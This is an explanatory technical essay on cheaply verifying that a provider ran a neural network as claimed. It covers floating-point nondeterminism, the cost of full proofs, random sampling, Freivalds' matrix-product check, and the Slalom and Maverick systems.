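# Cheap probabilistic checks of neural network computation

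## What is checked, and why exact comparison fails

Verifiable inference is the problem of checking that someone else's computer really ran a particular neural network on a particular input. The provider runs the model, and the verifier checks its work. The provider may be a company that sells access to a language model or an anonymous machine in a decentralised network. The verifier wants to obtain evidence with a small fraction of the computation needed to run the model, since a verifier that could rerun it would have little need for the provider.

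A full cryptographic proof can show that a provider ran the model as claimed, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore built lighter checks that catch most cheating with high probability. Some use Freivalds' check, a randomized test that verifies a matrix product without recomputing it. Others, such as TOPLOC, have the provider hand over a short record of the model's largest internal values. A third kind makes the provider commit to its whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts.

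*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways a provider can cheat: storing numbers with fewer bits (quantization), compressing the model's memory of earlier text, swapping in pruned or distilled weights, and adding an undisclosed system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds skipping layers, shortening the context, and reusing a cached answer to someone else's similar question. Most of these save the provider money, and the customer sees only the text, which usually looks fine.

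### Two failures without a cheat

The two best-documented failures seem to have involved no dishonesty at all. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, open with both.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, so anyone may serve it. Some vendors' services were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of when the model called external tools. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for a later version to misused decoding parameters, and calls the gap between third-party services and the company's own "widespread". *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account from the open-source serving engine vLLM, shows how an honest vendor can end up with such a gap. On a test where Moonshot's own service made about 1,300 successful tool calls, the same model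 running on vLLM made 218. The engine had dropped a setting without warning, so prompts ended without the marker that opens the model's turn. It also garbled empty messages, and its parser discarded tool calls with slightly unusual names. Fixing these problems raised the count to roughly a thousand.

The other case is Anthropic's, from August and September 2025. Karvonen and colleagues describe a single bug that kept the likeliest tokens from being chosen and produced stray Thai and Chinese characters. The company's own account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), separates these into different bugs and adds a third:

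- A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context. It touched 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration on one type of chip gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, hence the Thai characters.
- A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration altogether.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this for weeks, partly because the model tended to recover from isolated mistakes.

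These incidents occurred at different stages. The compiler fault occurred after the network had computed its scores, so a check limited to the network's matrix products would have missed it. The vLLM engine ran the network correctly, but on the wrong prompt, so a verifier who accepted the provider's version of the prompt would also have missed the error.

### The computation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and takes a weighted average of their values. The second multiplies each vector by large weight matrices,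 with a simple nonlinear function in between. Small normalization steps keep the numbers in range. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are called its activations.

After the last layer, one more matrix product gives a score, called a logit, to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling step then picks the next token. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it picks at random, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

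Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix products, and the weight matrices stay the same from one request to the next. The nonlinear steps and the sampling take much less computation, but a provider can cheat in them as well as in the matrix products.

A model processes a known text in one parallel pass, called prefill. It generates new tokens one at a time, called decode, because each token depends on those before it. During decode, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The two modes perform the same mathematical operations, but prefill is much faster per token. Each decode step reads the weights from the GPU's main memory to advance each text by a single token, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Prefill reads the weights once and applies them to thousands of tokens.

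The verifier can replay an answer faster than the provider generated it, because the full text is already known. It runs the prompt and answer together through its own copy of the model as one prefill and obtains the activations and logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of decode, so a replay takes perhaps a quarter of the original compute time. Using the provider's tokens as input also keeps the two computations aligned, so the verifier can compare each position separately. If it generated its own answer, it would be comparing different texts after the first differing token.

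The verifier still needs the weights and a suitable GPU. And it would be convenient if the recomputed numbers were the same numbers.

### Why two honest runs differ

Exact comparison usually fails because computers add floating-point numbers with limited precision and round after every step, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. The machine has rounded correctly in both cases. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and gets 102 different answers.

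Each entry of a matrix product in a large model is a sum of thousands of terms, and bf16, a common 16-bit format for activations, keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Because of rounding, the result can depend on the order in which the terms are added. The same matrix product, repeated a thousand times on the same GPU, gives identical bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because GPU cores run in parallel and their results are added as they finish.

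The main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums from start to finish. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the GPU program for that operation (the kernel) may split each sum into pieces, hand the pieces to different cores and add the partial results. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how they are rounded. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control.

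Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. It got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Two tokens had nearly equal scores, so a rounding difference changed which one the model chose, and that choice affected the rest of the answer.

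Batch-invariant kernels fix this problem by adding numbers in the same order for each request, whatever else is in the batch. For instance, they can cut long sums into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs were identical. In a small speed test, they took 42 seconds without much tuning, against 26 for the default engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the serving engine SGLang built on the same kernels. The kernels also give a token the same result in prefill and in decode, which a replaying verifier needs. If both parties run them on the same type of GPU with the same software, the verifier can replay once and test for exact equality.

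But that condition is hard to meet, because the guarantee lapses when the GPU model or software version changes. Ong and colleagues add the choice of attention implementation and the way a provider splits one model across several GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues mention that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can depend on other customers' tokens. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) collects measurements of how much outputs vary between set-ups. In one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model answered competition mathematics problems under twelve set-ups that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Outputs diverged on 96.6% of the problems in bf16 and 2.2% in 32-bit floating point (fp32), so more precision helps a great deal, but few providers would pay for it. Another study ran tens of thousands of small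 model variants on different makers' chips. Outputs agreed with those of an NVIDIA H200 for 99.8% of the variants on an AMD chip and 85.9% on an Apple one. Faulty operators caused some of the disagreement, so it overstates the effect of rounding alone.

The verifier therefore can't just compare a cryptographic hash of the provider's activations with a hash of its own. Cryptographic hashes change completely when a single input bit changes, so honest providers would fail constantly. Ong and colleagues raise this objection against Verisplit, an earlier scheme. A practical check needs a tolerance, the largest numerical difference the verifier accepts as hardware noise. But quantization, the cheat with the clearest financial motive, also shifts each number only slightly. Whatever tolerance the verifier sets, a provider may be able to save some money while staying within it.

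### What a full proof costs

In a full proof, the provider writes the whole computation as equations over exact integers and produces a certificate that all of them hold. Anyone can check the certificate without rerunning the model, and in many systems without seeing its weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give two reasons why producing the certificate takes so much computation and memory. GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the model.

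Much of the literature on probabilistic checks cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a single answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, but about 13 minutes is a fairer estimate. Both come from zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. Ong and colleagues multiplied that time by 2,000 output tokens to get 18 days, and Karvonen and colleagues repeat the figure. Xia and colleagues note that the 803 seconds cover a pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. One pass over a finished text covers all its positions, as in prefill, so there is no need to multiply by the number of output tokens.

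Newer systems are faster still. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole generated answers of two very small models, and reaches 1,855 tokens per minute with the work spread over many machines. FlashProve, presented in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and the system in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) handle models of commercial size. The speeds below come from different hardware and security settings, so only their orders of magnitude can usefully be compared.

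| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | one A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.9 | one CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 | one CPU server |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion used per token) | 111 | one H100 GPU |

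FlashProve's figure counts the tokens it processes. By default each of its proofs checks the choice of only one output token, according to Solberg.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times the prefill time of a normal deployment, per GPU. A replay takes less compute than the original run. So the overhead of these two systems, though still considered too high, is now a factor of tens. Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request might well be acceptable for an occasional audit, but hardly for every message.

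Full proofs also face the noise problem, and they avoid it by changing the model. Sable proves the computation of an integer version of the network in which every rounding step has one permitted result, and the provider must serve that version. On a standard text sample, the integer version's top choice of next token matches the bf16 model's at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the integer version scores within 1.6 points of the original on a general-knowledge test. Song objects that the integer model in such systems "is not what runs" in production, where providers use floating point. A provider that wants to keep its existing engine cannot yet use these proofs.

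### Errors, commitments and the sampling rule

A probabilistic check can accept a wrong computation, and the probability that it does so is its soundness error. It can also reject an honest computation, which is a false positive. Widening the tolerance lowers the rate of false positives but raises the soundness error.

The verifier's second saving is to inspect only some of the work. Suppose a fraction f of the items is wrong, where an item may be an answer, a layer or a single matrix product. One item picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks n items independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one wrong item is

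1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of missing every bad item is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the verifier catches the provider about 95% of the time. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of items, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for ten thousand.

The same idea can reduce the work of full proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some segments of a model's computation. On a small model, proving seven of 47 segments, five of them chosen at random, took 22% as long as proving them all. But if a provider tampers with just one of the 40-odd segments open to random choice, checking five of them catches it only about one time in nine.

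The formula assumes that the set of wrong items was settled before the verifier chose which items to check. A provider that knows the sample in advance can compute those items correctly and cheat on the rest. To prevent this, the provider sends a commitment, a short value that binds it to its data before it learns which parts the verifier will inspect. The provider can later reveal the data at chosen positions and show that it matches the commitment, but it cannot change that data.

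Some schemes have no live verifier to choose the sample, so the provider derives it from a hash of its own commitment. A dishonest provider can then change a minor detail of the commitment, recompute the sample, and repeat until the sample misses every wrong item. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts while requiring the overall chance of success to stay below 2^−40. That takes 105 checks in each of three groups of items if half the work is wrong, and 691 in each if a tenth is wrong. The guarantee only applies when the fraction of wrong work reaches a threshold the designer picks. At Song's default of one half, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer without violating the guarantee.

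The formula also assumes that inspecting a wrong item always exposes it. If inspection misses a wrong item with probability m, the effective fraction falls from f to f(1 − m). Noise also causes false positives, which accumulate in the same way. If a test wrongly rejects one honestly computed item in a thousand, checking 300 items from an honest provider will produce at least one rejection about 26% of the time. A verifier that checks many items must therefore either make each test very lenient or judge the scores of many items together.

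How much protection these checks give depends on the provider's goal. A provider that quantizes its model to save money does so on a large share of its traffic, so a few dozen checks will probably catch it if the test can detect quantization at all. If a provider alters only one answer in a million, for one particular customer, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of catching it.

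## Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Matrix products make up nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, so a fast way to check them covers most of the computation. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in 1977.

Suppose a verifier has two n × n matrices A and B, and a provider returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The verifier then takes three steps:

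1. Draw a random vector r with n entries.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Accept C if A(Br) = Cr, and reject it otherwise.

Matrix multiplication is associative, so A(Br) is the same vector as (AB)r. If C is correct, the two sides agree for every r, and the check has no false positives. (This requires exact arithmetic. On a GPU, rounding can make the two sides differ even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs a tolerance.)

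The position of the brackets lets the verifier avoid multiplying A by B. The verifier instead multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 8192, a common width in large language models, that is about 201 million multiplications instead of 550 billion.

### An example

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the provider returns [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. If the verifier draws only zeros and ones, there are four possible vectors:

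| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The wrong number is in the second column of C, which gets multiplied by the second entry of r. The check catches the error whenever that entry isn't zero, which is the case for half of the possible vectors. If the verifier drew each entry from the whole numbers 0 to 100 instead, the check would miss the error in only one draw in 101.

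A vector without zeros can also miss an error, because errors in the same row can cancel. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the first row of AB − C is (1, −1). The same errors occur here if the provider returns 18 and 23 instead of 19 and 22. With r = (1, 1), the verifier adds the two numbers, gets the correct total of 41, and accepts. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) expose this error.

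### Why a wrong product rarely passes

Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry. Call it d, and say it is in row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero, and for row i this means

d·r_j + s = 0,

where s is the sum of the other entries of that row, each times its entry of r.

The verifier can draw r_j last, when s is already fixed. The left side is then s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These two values differ, so at most one is zero, and the verifier detects the error with probability at least 1/2. This holds whatever the other entries are, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

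Drawing from more values lowers this probability. Suppose the verifier works in a field of p elements, such as the integers modulo a prime p, where it can divide by anything except zero. The equation d·r_j + s = 0 has exactly one solution, r_j = −s/d, and a random r_j equals it with probability 1/p. More generally, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) state in *Slalom* that if the verifier draws the entries from any set S of field elements, the soundness error is at most 1/|S|.

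This requires a prime modulus. Modulo 8, if the only error in C is an entry that is off by 4, half of the draws miss it, because 4·r_j = 0 for every even r_j. The prime p must also be larger than the range of values C can contain, because an entry that is off by exactly p equals the correct value modulo p.

The bound is the same however large the error is and however many entries are wrong. It is a worst case, and the false 51 above reaches it. If D has k linearly independent rows, the error passes only if r satisfies k separate conditions, so the probability falls to 1/p^k. A provider that computes with different weights will usually spread errors over many rows, so it is far less likely to pass than one that alters a single entry.

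Recomputing randomly chosen entries of C is an inefficient way to check the product. If only one of the 67 million entries of an 8192 × 8192 product is wrong, the verifier needs about 200 million random picks to find it with 95% confidence. Each pick takes 8192 multiplications, so the verifier would do about three times the work of computing the whole product. Freivalds' check avoids this search because each entry of Cr depends on a full row of C.

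### Repetition and randomness

If the verifier repeats the check with k independent random vectors, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most 1/2^k for vectors of zeros and ones, and at most 1/p^k for vectors over a field of p elements. With the prime p = 2^31 − 1, two runs reduce the soundness error to about one in 4.6 × 10^18, which takes 62 runs with zeros and ones. The university lecture notes *INF 554* recommend 100 runs of the 0/1 version and compare the remaining risk with that of an error caused by cosmic rays. IBM measured roughly one memory error a month per 256 megabytes in 1996, and at that rate a given byte is more likely to flip in a given second than the check is to accept a wrong product.

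*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents a variant in which the verifier draws one random field element t, instead of n separate ones, and uses the vector (t, t², ..., tⁿ). A wrong row of C then gives a nonzero polynomial in t of degree at most n, which has at most n roots, so the soundness error is at most n/p. For n = 8192 and the prime above, that is about one in 262,000 per run. The chance of missing an error is higher than with n separate random numbers, but the challenge fits in a single number, which helps when the verifier has to send it to someone.

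Freivalds' check needs some randomness. Chen proves that in exact real arithmetic, a method that always gives the right verdict needs essentially as many steps as multiplying the matrices. According to an OpenAI preprint of November 2026, which Maier discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the number of steps for multiplication grows as n^(9/4). Freivalds' check needs only about n² steps. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) give a faster deterministic method for products with few wrong entries in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*. That method suits a result damaged in transmission, but a verifier has no reason to assume that a cheating provider would make only a few errors.

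### Checking one token at a time

During decode, the model multiplies each weight matrix W by a single vector x for the current token. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) points out that Freivalds' check saves no computation in this case. To test a claimed result y = Wx, the verifier multiplies from the left by a random row vector r^T and compares (r^T W)x with r^T y. For an n × n matrix W, computing r^T W takes n² multiplications, as many as computing Wx. Multiplying from the right doesn't help either, because x has only one column, so r would be a single number and the verifier would have to compute Wx itself.

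The verifier can keep the computation per token small by waiting until an answer is complete. It can then combine the vectors that entered W at each token into a matrix and check them all as one matrix product, computing r^T W only once for the whole batch. But by then the customer has already read the unchecked answer.

The other way is to precompute. Because the weights are fixed, the verifier can draw r in advance, compute v = r^T W once, and store both vectors. For every later token it only has to check that

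v·x = r·y.

If y is correct, both sides equal r^T Wx. If y is wrong, then y − Wx has a nonzero entry, so by the argument above the error passes with probability at most 1/p. Each side takes n multiplications.

With W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and r = (2, 5), the verifier stores v = (2·1 + 5·3, 2·2 + 5·4) = (17, 24). For x = (5, 7), the provider should return y = (19, 43). The verifier computes 17·5 + 24·7 = 253 and 2·19 + 5·43 = 253, and accepts. If the provider returns (19, 44), the second sum is 258 and the verifier rejects.

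The table gives the number of multiplications for an 8192 × 8192 matrix W:

| Task | Computing the result | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| W times another 8192 × 8192 matrix | 550 billion | 201 million |
| W times the vectors of 1,000 tokens | 67 billion | 83 million |
| W times one token's vector, new r | 67 million | 67 million |
| W times one token's vector, stored v | 67 million | 16,384 |

In the last row, the check takes 4,096 times fewer operations than the computation. It also needs far less memory. After the setup, the verifier can delete the weights and keep only two vectors for each matrix, 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million, so a verifier without a GPU could check a model that it would be unable to run.

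The setup ties the check to a particular model. The verifier has to compute v from the weights that the provider promised to use, or have someone it trusts with r compute it. If the provider then runs a quantized copy of W, its results differ from Wx and almost certainly fail the check.

### Keeping the vector from the provider

The proof assumes that the error is fixed and r is random. A provider that knows r before it answers can choose an error that the test misses. In the small example, where r = (2, 5), it can add 5 to the first entry of y and subtract 2 from the second. The wrong result (24, 41) still gives 2·24 + 5·41 = 253, so it passes.

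In a real model, a provider that knows r could stop multiplying each x by W. It can compute v itself, as the verifier did. For each token, it then chooses 8,191 of the 8,192 entries of y arbitrarily and solves for the last one so that r·y = v·x. It would pass every time while doing about as little work as the verifier.

The first condition is therefore that the provider must fix its answer before it learns r. It can send either the full result or a commitment that it opens later. The inputs must also be fixed before then, since a provider that can change x after seeing r can cheat in the same way.

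A provider that derives r from a hash of its own commitment can keep changing the commitment until it gets an r that fails to detect the error. If the test runs only once and r contains only zeros and ones, about two tries are enough. To meet Song's limits of 2^64 tries and an overall risk of 2^−40 that a wrong product passes, the designer needs four runs over a field of about 2^31 elements.

Succinct proofs, which are short certificates that a computation was correct, use Freivalds' check under the same rule. Proving a k × k product directly takes on the order of k³ equations, and Freivalds' check reduces this to k². *LAMP* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduces it further by encoding the matrices with an error-correcting code, so that only a few sampled positions need to be checked. The prover commits to the encoded matrices before deriving those positions. For k = 4,096, LAMP needed 30.3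 times fewer equations than a proof using Freivalds' check alone, and produced the proof 8.43 times faster.

With precomputation, the verifier draws r before the first request and reuses it for every token, so most answers come after r and the required order of events is harder to keep. The second condition is that a reused r stays secret. The vector v = r^T W must also stay secret, because a provider that sees it can usually solve for r when the weights are public.

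The provider can also learn about r from the verifier's decisions. Suppose r consists of zeros and ones, and the provider alters only the first entry of y. If the verifier accepts, the first entry of r must be 0, and the provider can falsify that entry in every later answer. It could work out the whole vector by testing each position in turn.

A large field makes such guessing slow. Tramèr and Boneh show that reusing the same secret vector for m checks multiplies the soundness error by at most m. With p = 2^31 − 1, a provider that submits a million wrong results has about one chance in 2,100 of getting any of them accepted. With two secret vectors, the chance is one in 4.6 trillion. In exact arithmetic, a rejection proves that the result is wrong, so a careful verifier would change its vectors or its provider long before a million attempts. Merbaum and colleagues still consider this gradual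 leakage a weakness, and Maverick works without a secret vector.

Keeping r secret also limits what the verifier can show to others. If a result fails the check, the verifier can publish r, and anyone with the weights can confirm the mismatch. Only a wrong result can produce a mismatch, so it doesn't matter how the verifier chose r. Once r is public, the verifier has to draw a new vector and repeat the setup. A passed check is much weaker evidence for an outsider, because a verifier colluding with the provider could have picked an r that misses the error.

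### What the check leaves out

Freivalds' check establishes that y = Wx for a particular W and x, so the verifier has to check the rest of the model's work by other means. *CommitLLM*, an audit protocol that LambdaClass developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, combines secret test vectors with separate checks for the other parts of the computation.

Freivalds' test can't check the nonlinear functions between the matrix products. The test works because multiplying by r before or after the matrix gives the same result, but a random combination of a nonlinear function's outputs can't be predicted from a random combination of its inputs. The verifier usually recomputes these functions itself, which takes little computation. Tramèr and Boneh found that they took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network.

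Attention also multiplies matrices, but both factors are activations. The keys and values differ for every request, so the verifier has no fixed matrix from which to precompute v. During decode, the model compares a single query with all the stored keys. This is again a matrix-vector product, so checking it with a newly drawn r saves no computation. The verifier must also establish that the keys and values are the ones the model computed for the earlier tokens. If a provider drops half of the KV cache to save memory and multiplies the remaining half correctly, every product still passes the test.

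A provider can multiply the right weights by the wrong vector, as the vLLM server did when it left a marker out of its prompts. To rule this out, the verifier must start from its own copy of the prompt and compute each matrix's input from the outputs it has already checked. Otherwise the provider could run the first layers on one text and the later layers on another, or skip some layers.

The provider can compute every logit correctly and still sample the wrong token, or use a different temperature from the one the customer asked for. At temperature 0, the verifier can check that the chosen token has the highest logit. At higher temperatures, an unlikely token may have been sampled correctly, so the verifier also needs to know which random numbers the provider used.

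## Handing matrix products to an untrusted processor: Slalom and Maverick

Freivalds' check is most useful when a verifier has a slow trusted processor and access to a fast untrusted one. The slow processor can compute the small nonlinear steps, send the matrix products to the fast one, and check the results. Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2018, was the first well-known system to run neural networks this way.

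Slalom's trusted processor is an enclave, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Tramèr and Boneh used Intel's version, SGX. The enclave sits inside the provider's server, but a distant customer can still rely on it because the chip signs a statement of which program the enclave is running. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's key.

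The simplest way to get trustworthy answers is to run the whole network in the enclave, but this is slow. The SGX chips of the time had 128 MB of protected memory, while the image-recognition network VGG16 needs about 550 MB, and using more than one CPU thread brought little benefit. On MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, the enclave processed 16 images per second, while an ordinary GPU processed 900. Slalom therefore runs the linear layers on a GPU in the same server and uses the enclave to verify the results. In image networks, many of these layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the picture. The same check works for them because they are also linear.

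### One layer, step by step

Before any request arrives, the enclave draws a secret random vector r for the weight matrix W and stores v = r^T W, as in the precomputed version of Freivalds' check. A layer then takes five steps:

1. **Conversion.** Slalom multiplies every weight and every input by 2^8 = 256 and rounds to the nearest integer. A weight of 0.37 becomes 95, and an input of 1.2 becomes 307.
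2. **Product.** The GPU computes y = Wx with these integers and returns y.
3. **Check.** The enclave computes r·y and v·x modulo the prime p = 2^24 − 3 and rejects the result if they differ. It does this with two independent vectors.
4. **Rescaling.** A product of two converted numbers contains the factor 256 twice, so the enclave divides by 256 and rounds again. In the example, 95 × 307 = 29,165 becomes 114. This stands for 114/256, or 0.445, and the exact product is 0.444.
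5. **Nonlinearity.** The enclave applies the nonlinear function, and the result is the next layer's input.

If the inputs are not secret, the GPU doesn't have to wait for the enclave between layers. It can run the whole network and send every layer's output at the end. The enclave then checks the layers in order, computing each next input from the output it just checked, so the GPU cannot switch to a different image halfway through.

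The entries of r are integers between −2^19 and 2^19, so a wrong product passes both tests with probability about 2^−40. For a network of 50 layers, the chance that any wrong result passes is less than one in 22 billion.

Integers remove the noise problem because their sum is the same in every order. The GPU and the enclave get identical results, so the verifier can set its tolerance to zero. The numbers must stay smaller than p to avoid wrapping around. Tramèr and Boneh chose p just below 2^24 because 32-bit floating point represents every integer up to that size exactly. This lets the GPU do exact integer arithmetic on its fast floating-point units. The enclave uses 64-bit floating point for the check, which is exact for integers up to 2^53.

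The integer version of a network is slightly less accurate than the original. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the conversion lowered the accuracy of VGG16 from 71.0% to 70.6%, of MobileNet from 70.7% to 70.5%, and of the 50-layer version of ResNet from 76.9% to 76.4%. The provider has to serve the integer version, because the check would reject even honestly computed results from the original floating-point network.

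### Speed and hidden inputs

The table compares Slalom with running everything in the enclave:

| Network | Speedup, checking only | Speedup, checking and hiding inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet | 3.6× | not reported |
| MobileNet, fused variant | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |

VGG16 gains the most, partly because the stored check vectors reduce what the enclave must hold from 550 MB to 36 MB. Tramèr and Boneh also repeated the test on the same CPU outside the enclave, where the memory limit doesn't apply, and checking VGG16 was still up to 19.5 times faster than running it.

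MobileNet gains little from Slalom because its designers had already removed most of the multiplications. With two test vectors, the enclave needs at least two multiplications for each number that enters or leaves a layer, and computing a MobileNet layer directly doesn't take many more. The fused variant drops the nonlinear function between two neighbouring convolutions, so the enclave can check both as one linear step. With Slalom, the standard MobileNet processes about 58 images per second, compared with 900 on the unprotected GPU. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of the running time, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

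To hide an input x from the GPU, the enclave adds a random vector z, called a mask, and sends x + z. The GPU returns W(x + z) = Wx + Wz, and the enclave subtracts Wz, which it computed beforehand. Masking roughly halves the speed for VGG16 and requires the two processors to exchange data after every layer.

The reported speeds exclude the time spent preparing the masks. The enclave can use each mask only once, because two inputs hidden by the same mask reveal their difference. So for every request it must compute a new Wz for each layer, which takes as much linear work as running the network. The scheme makes sense only if requests come irregularly and the enclave has idle time between them. The ResNet figures with hidden inputs come from a preliminary version without properly constructed masks, so they measure only speed.

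Slalom's guarantee also depends on the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that by 2018 researchers had already found ways to extract secrets from SGX, and a provider that learns r can pass the check with wrong results. They also leave open the problem of training, where the weights change after every step, so the enclave cannot keep reusing v.

Newer designs for trusted hardware still draw on Slalom. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small protected module that sits beside a GPU and helps two servers compute on private data. The module has a test that catches wrong results from the GPU. If the module must use a matrix product before that test, it can run an optional check modelled on Slalom's. In this check, the module locks the exact bytes of both matrices and the claimed product before drawing its random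 vectors. Xue and colleagues left the optional check off in every configuration they evaluated.

### A cheap check for one token

Merbaum and colleagues applied the idea to language models in September 2026. In their system, Maverick, the user's own computer does the checking, which needs no enclave. The system is designed for a user who wants to run a public model too large for a laptop but doesn't trust the provider that runs it.

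During decode, drawing a new challenge vector r saves the verifier no work, and a stored r can leak. Maverick reduces the work needed for a new challenge by using an r with very few nonzero entries. If only 31 of 8192 entries are nonzero, the verifier combines just 31 rows of W. But a single wrong entry in y is caught only if it falls on one of those 31 positions, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

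An error-correcting code fixes this. Such a code turns a list of numbers into a longer list, in a way that makes any change to the original list affect many places in the longer one. Take W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and x = (5, 7) again. The correct result is (19, 43), and the provider returns (19, 44). A very small code keeps both rows and adds two combinations of them:

| Encoded row | Its entries | Entries times x | Same combination of the returned y |
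|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 2) | 19 | 19 |
| second | (3, 4) | 43 | 44 |
| first + second | (4, 6) | 62 | 63 |
| first + 2 × second | (7, 10) | 105 | 107 |

Encoding spreads the error from one of two numbers to three of four. With this code, any error changes at least three of the four rows, so a verifier that tests one row at random catches it with probability at least 3/4.

At full size, the verifier picks 31 encoded rows at random, multiplies each by a random number, adds up the results and then compares a single number on each side. If the code spreads every error over at least half of the encoded rows, all 31 picks miss it with probability at most 2^−31. The random multipliers may also cancel the error, with probability about one in two billion. Two rounds bring the soundness error to about one in 10^18. For an 8192 × 8192 matrix, combining the rows takes about 508,000 multiplications,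 while the product takes 67 million. The verifier must also encode y, but the work for this grows only in proportion to the length of y.

Someone has to encode the weight matrices in advance. On one CPU thread, this took 273 seconds for a single 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, including the tables for hiding inputs. The encoded matrices contain no secret, so the provider can compute them once and publish them, and anyone can compare them with the public weights. Slalom's v, by contrast, has to be computed where the provider cannot see it.

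### Following a whole answer

In Maverick's verification-only mode, the user sends the prompt as usual. The provider runs the entire model and streams back the output of every product with a weight matrix. For the model Qwen3-32B, that is 257 vectors per token, four for each of the 64 layers and one for the logits. The verifier starts from its own copy of the prompt and computes the normalization, attention and other nonlinear steps itself, which gives it the inputs it needs to check each product. At the end, it confirms that the provider chose the token with the highest logit.

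Because the verifier computes attention with its own KV cache, the provider can't skip layers, drop part of the context or add a hidden system prompt. Merbaum and colleagues tested only greedy decoding. They note that random sampling would also work if both sides derived the random numbers from an agreed seed.

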